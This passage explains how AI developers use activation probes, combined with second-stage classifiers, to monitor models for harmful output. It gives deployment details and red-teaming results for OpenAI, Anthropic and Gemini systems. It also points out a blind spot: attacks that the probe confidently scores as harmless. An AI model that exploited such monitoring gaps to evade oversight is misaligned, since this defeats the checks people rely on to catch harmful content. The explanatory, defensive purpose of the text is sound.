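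Robustness to noise in the weights would rule out contorted solutions such as the elephants, but not rotations. It therefore makes most sense combined with refitting, since a new probe can learn more easily from a representation without extreme stretching.

### Probes in deployed systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use activation probes with a second check. OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes their continued use for higher-risk cases. If the activations suggest the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ, so it doesn't rely on a probe trained on one model working unchanged on the next.

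Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a probe combined with a stronger classifier. The system requires about 1 percent more computation and refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests during a month of use. In over 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak (a single strategy that works across many requests). Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than outputs. The test is stronger evidence for the combined system than for that claim, because the attackers faced the text classifier as well as the probes.

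Kramár and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for Gemini, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones. The language model handles fewer than 10 percent of requests, and the combination misses fewer attacks than the language model alone.

A false alarm from the probe only triggers the second check, so developers can set the probe to flag requests readily. But the second check won't catch an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless, unless another classifier also screens the traffic. OpenAI's system runs text-based topic classifiers alongside the activation classifiers and escalates a conversation if any of them flags it. On deliberately difficult examples, the whole monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8 percent of the biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity cases.
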